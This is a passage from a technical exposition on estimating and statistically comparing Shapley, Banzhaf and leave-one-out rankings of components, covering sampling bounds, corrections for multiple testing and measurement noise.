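Two more evaluations, v(N) and v(empty set), can show that there are interactions among three or more components. Shapley values add up to v(N) − v(empty set), so if all interactions are at most pairwise, the means of the two scores must add up to the same total. In the example of Gourvès and colleagues, the means add up to 8.5 instead of 10, which reveals the three-way term. A matching total is weaker evidence that larger interactions are absent, since those with opposite signs can cancel.

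### Sampling sibling gaps

For a pair that remains open, the Shapley difference can be estimated directly:

1. Draw a size k uniformly from 0 to n−2.
2. Draw a coalition T of that size at random from the other n−2 components.
3. Evaluate v(T∪{i}) and v(T∪{j}), and record the gap between them.

For a given k, the expected gap is d_k. Each k has probability 1/(n−1), so the overall expected gap is the simple average of the d_k. Jia and colleagues proved that this average equals the Shapley difference, so the mean of the recorded gaps is an unbiased estimate of that difference.

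Grouping the gaps by k shows where the order flips. Take the earlier example in which model i solves one problem that no other model solves and model j solves ten problems that four others also solve, and suppose there are 18 models in all. With enough draws, the group means approach these values, in problems solved:

| Other models present | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
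| Average gap, i minus j | −9 | −4.5 | −1.7 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1 |

The order flips when the coalition grows from six other models to seven. The average over all 17 sizes is −1, matching the Shapley difference calculated earlier. Drawing the same number of coalitions at every size estimates the same average as choosing the size k at random, with no more variance.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value. If v lies between 0 and 1, every gap lies between −1 and 1, and the mean of m draws misses the true difference by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−mε²/2). Keeping the error below 0.05 with 95 percent confidence therefore takes 2·ln(40)/0.05², or about 2,950 draws. At two evaluations per draw, that is about 5,900 evaluations.

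For small systems, an exact check takes fewer evaluations than sampling. A pair among 12 components has 1,024 gaps, each requiring two evaluations, so checking the pair exactly takes 2,048. Evaluating all 4,096 coalitions checks all 66 pairs. For a single pair, sampling to this precision saves evaluations only when there are at least 14 components. With 14, the exact check takes 8,192 evaluations.

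For large systems, an error of 0.05 is too coarse. If v lies between 0 and 1, the Shapley values of 1,000 heads add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the worst possible spread of gaps, requires about 30 million draws to resolve a difference of 0.0005. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.01, the normal approximation requires only about 1,500. A small pilot sample can estimate the standard deviation before the main run.

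Using the same T for both components can also reduce the number of draws needed. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025) point out in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* that the variance of a difference falls as the covariance of the two measurements rises. If v(T∪{i}) and v(T∪{j}) have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, using the same T reaches the same precision with a tenth as many draws as using separate ones.

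### Covering all pairs at once

The method of Kolpaczki and colleagues also reuses evaluations across pairs. It draws a coalition S, then removes each member in turn and adds each non-member in turn. These n+1 evaluations give a marginal contribution for every component. When S contains both i and j or neither, which happens in two draws out of three, the difference between their contributions is a sibling gap. With 12 components, 13 evaluations give gaps for 44 of the 66 pairs on average. Very small and very large T are overrepresented among these gaps. Averaging the gaps within each size of T, and then across sizes, corrects for this.

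Jia and colleagues' own estimator uses single coalitions instead of siblings. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"*, show that many of these coalitions are wasted, because a coalition that contains both components or neither adds nothing to the estimate of their difference. With n components, the useful share of coalitions is 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)), or 13 percent for 1,000 components. In practice, they found that the estimator had no significant advantage over sampling random orders.

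Coalition ablation covers all pairs more efficiently, because every evaluation counts towards every component's score. It evaluates many random coalitions, keeping each component with probability one half. The estimated Banzhaf value of component i is the average value of the coalitions with i minus the average value of those without it. Li and Yu (2023), in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, extend this estimator to other keep-probabilities. Repeating the estimate at several keep-probabilities traces the curve g(p) for all pairs and shows roughly where each pair's order flips. The estimates for a single pair are noisier than with siblings, since the two components' scores come from different coalitions.

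### Undecided pairs and tied groups

Testing 66 pairs at the 5 percent level would produce about three false orderings if all the components were equal. Dividing the 5 percent among the pairs limits the chance of even one false ordering to 5 percent. Each pair then needs about 6,300 draws under Hoeffding's inequality instead of 2,950. With 1,000 heads, which form 499,500 pairs, each pair needs about 13,450.

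*Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2023) turns corrected pairwise tests into a range of possible ranks for each feature. If the tests place two of five features above feature A and one below it, A's range runs from third to fourth. The method guarantees with 95 percent confidence that every range contains the feature's true rank. A strict ranking can mislead because the order can depend on the sample. In the paper's model of bicycle hire, two features swapped places depending on which 50 observations were used to compute the SHAP values. One order appeared in 69 percent of 1,000 samples and the other in 29 percent.

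Comparing Shapley and leave-one-out rankings in this way gives three possible outcomes for each pair of components. The rankings agree if both separate the components in the same order and conflict if both separate them in opposite orders. Otherwise, the pair is undecided. A sample can't prove an exact tie, but it can show that a difference is smaller than a margin the analyst considers negligible, such as 1 percentage point. The analyst can report components within that margin of each other as a tied group.

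Correcting for all pairs makes small differences hard to detect, so *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) verifies only the top of the list. Its procedure tests the leading feature against all the others, then the next feature against those below it, and stops at the first failure. The tests assume independent scores, but sibling sampling deliberately correlates them. Goldwasser and Hooker report that the tests remained valid, if somewhat conservative, under mild correlation. For sibling gaps, the paired tests of Neuhof and Benjamini are the more natural choice.

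Goldwasser and Hooker warn against drawing coalitions until a difference becomes significant. An ordinary test repeated after every batch has more chances to produce a false positive. Fixing the number of draws in advance avoids this problem, as does using a sequential test, which accounts for repeated looks at the data.

### Fitting a transformed sum

For a different diagnostic, Wang and colleagues use the coalitions evaluated for Shapley estimates to fit a transformed sum, f(total weight of S), where f never decreases. A linear layer learns the weights, and a small network with non-negative weights learns f. The normalised residual is the mean squared error on new coalitions divided by the variance of v. It is 0 for a perfect fit and 1 for a fit no better than always predicting the average.

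Wang and colleagues tested whether this residual predicts how well Shapley values select training data. For each dataset, they made 200 versions with up to half the labels flipped, and used 40,000 coalitions for each version. When the residual was low, the training sets chosen by Shapley value came close to the best sets found by random search. When it was high, selection quality varied too much to predict. The residual worked for comparing versions of the same dataset, but they are less confident about using it to compare datasets from different domains.

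These experiments measure selection quality, not agreement with leave-one-out. Shapley values and leave-one-out scores can order two components differently even when the residual is very small, though not when it is exactly zero on all coalitions. Suppose the values of 12 components simply add up, with component 1 worth 0.10, component 2 worth 0.08 and the others 0.082 each. If the value of the full set without component 1 is then raised from 0.90 to 0.93, the leave-one-out score of component 1 drops to 0.07, below that of component 2, but its Shapley value stays 0.017 above component 2's. Because only one coalition in 4,096 has changed, the best additive fit has a normalised residual of at most about 0.00001.

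The residual does not detect this reversal because it averages over random coalitions, most of which contain about half the components. Measuring the error separately on the n coalitions that lack one component would reveal the reversal, and the 2n initial evaluations already cover those coalitions. A high residual is not evidence of disagreement either. As *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* notes, a transformed sum requires contributions to have the same ranking in every coalition, but the Shapley and leave-one-out rankings can agree without this.

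### Noise in the value function

The bounds above treat each v(S) as a fixed number, but its measured value can vary from run to run. Lu and colleagues gave each coalition 300 attempts. If those attempts were independent and half succeeded, the standard error would be 2.9 percentage points for one coalition and 4.1 points for the difference between two agents' leave-one-out scores. The 4.1-point error is larger than the median Shapley value under ablation, so near-ties should be common. Comparing sibling teams task by task reduces the error, since both teams face the same easy and hard tasks.

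Averaging over more coalitions also reduces the error in a pair's difference. The next table shows how many times smaller this error is than with leave-one-out, assuming that every coalition is evaluated once, with independent errors of equal size.

| Score | 5 components | 12 components |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| Banzhaf | 2.8 | 32 |

The same ratios appear in Wang and Jia's proof that the Banzhaf value tolerates the most noise. The Shapley value tolerates less because it gives a lot of weight to the few smallest and largest coalitions, so an error in the value of one of those coalitions matters more.

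Much of this advantage disappears if the experimenter samples gaps and reruns v at every draw, even for coalitions already evaluated. Errors in v then shrink with the square root of the number of draws under any of the three scores. Repeated runs can also reduce the error in leave-one-out. If each evaluation has an error of 1 point, about 31 runs of each sibling set are enough to distinguish a gap of 0.5 points from zero at the 95 percent level.

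Li and Yu dispute the claim that the Banzhaf value is always the most stable choice. In their noise model, each coalition's error is a product of one random factor per component. The best probability of keeping each component in a coalition depends on whether small or large coalitions are noisier. If the factors for present and absent components are uncorrelated and the absent ones have three times the variance, the best probability is 3/4. Their experiments compared rankings across ten random seeds, and no single probability was best on every dataset.

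Other evidence for Banzhaf weights comes from changing the metric or the training data. Tamine and colleagues offer an explanation for the earlier finding that changing the metric usually alters Banzhaf rankings less than Shapley rankings. On data about Titanic passengers, the metrics agreed most at intermediate coalition sizes, where the Banzhaf value has most of its weight. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) added noise points to a training set. The Banzhaf values of the original points did not change. Their total Shapley value fell by more than 25 percent, but that does not show that their ranking changed.

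A Banzhaf ranking can be stable, hardly changing between runs, and still differ from both the Shapley and leave-one-out rankings. With many components, the Banzhaf value gives almost no weight to the leave-one-out gap.

Noise can also make the rankings seem to agree more than they do, as in the small agent teams, because both use the leave-one-out gap and so share any error in measuring it. Measuring the gap in separate runs for each ranking removes this shared error.
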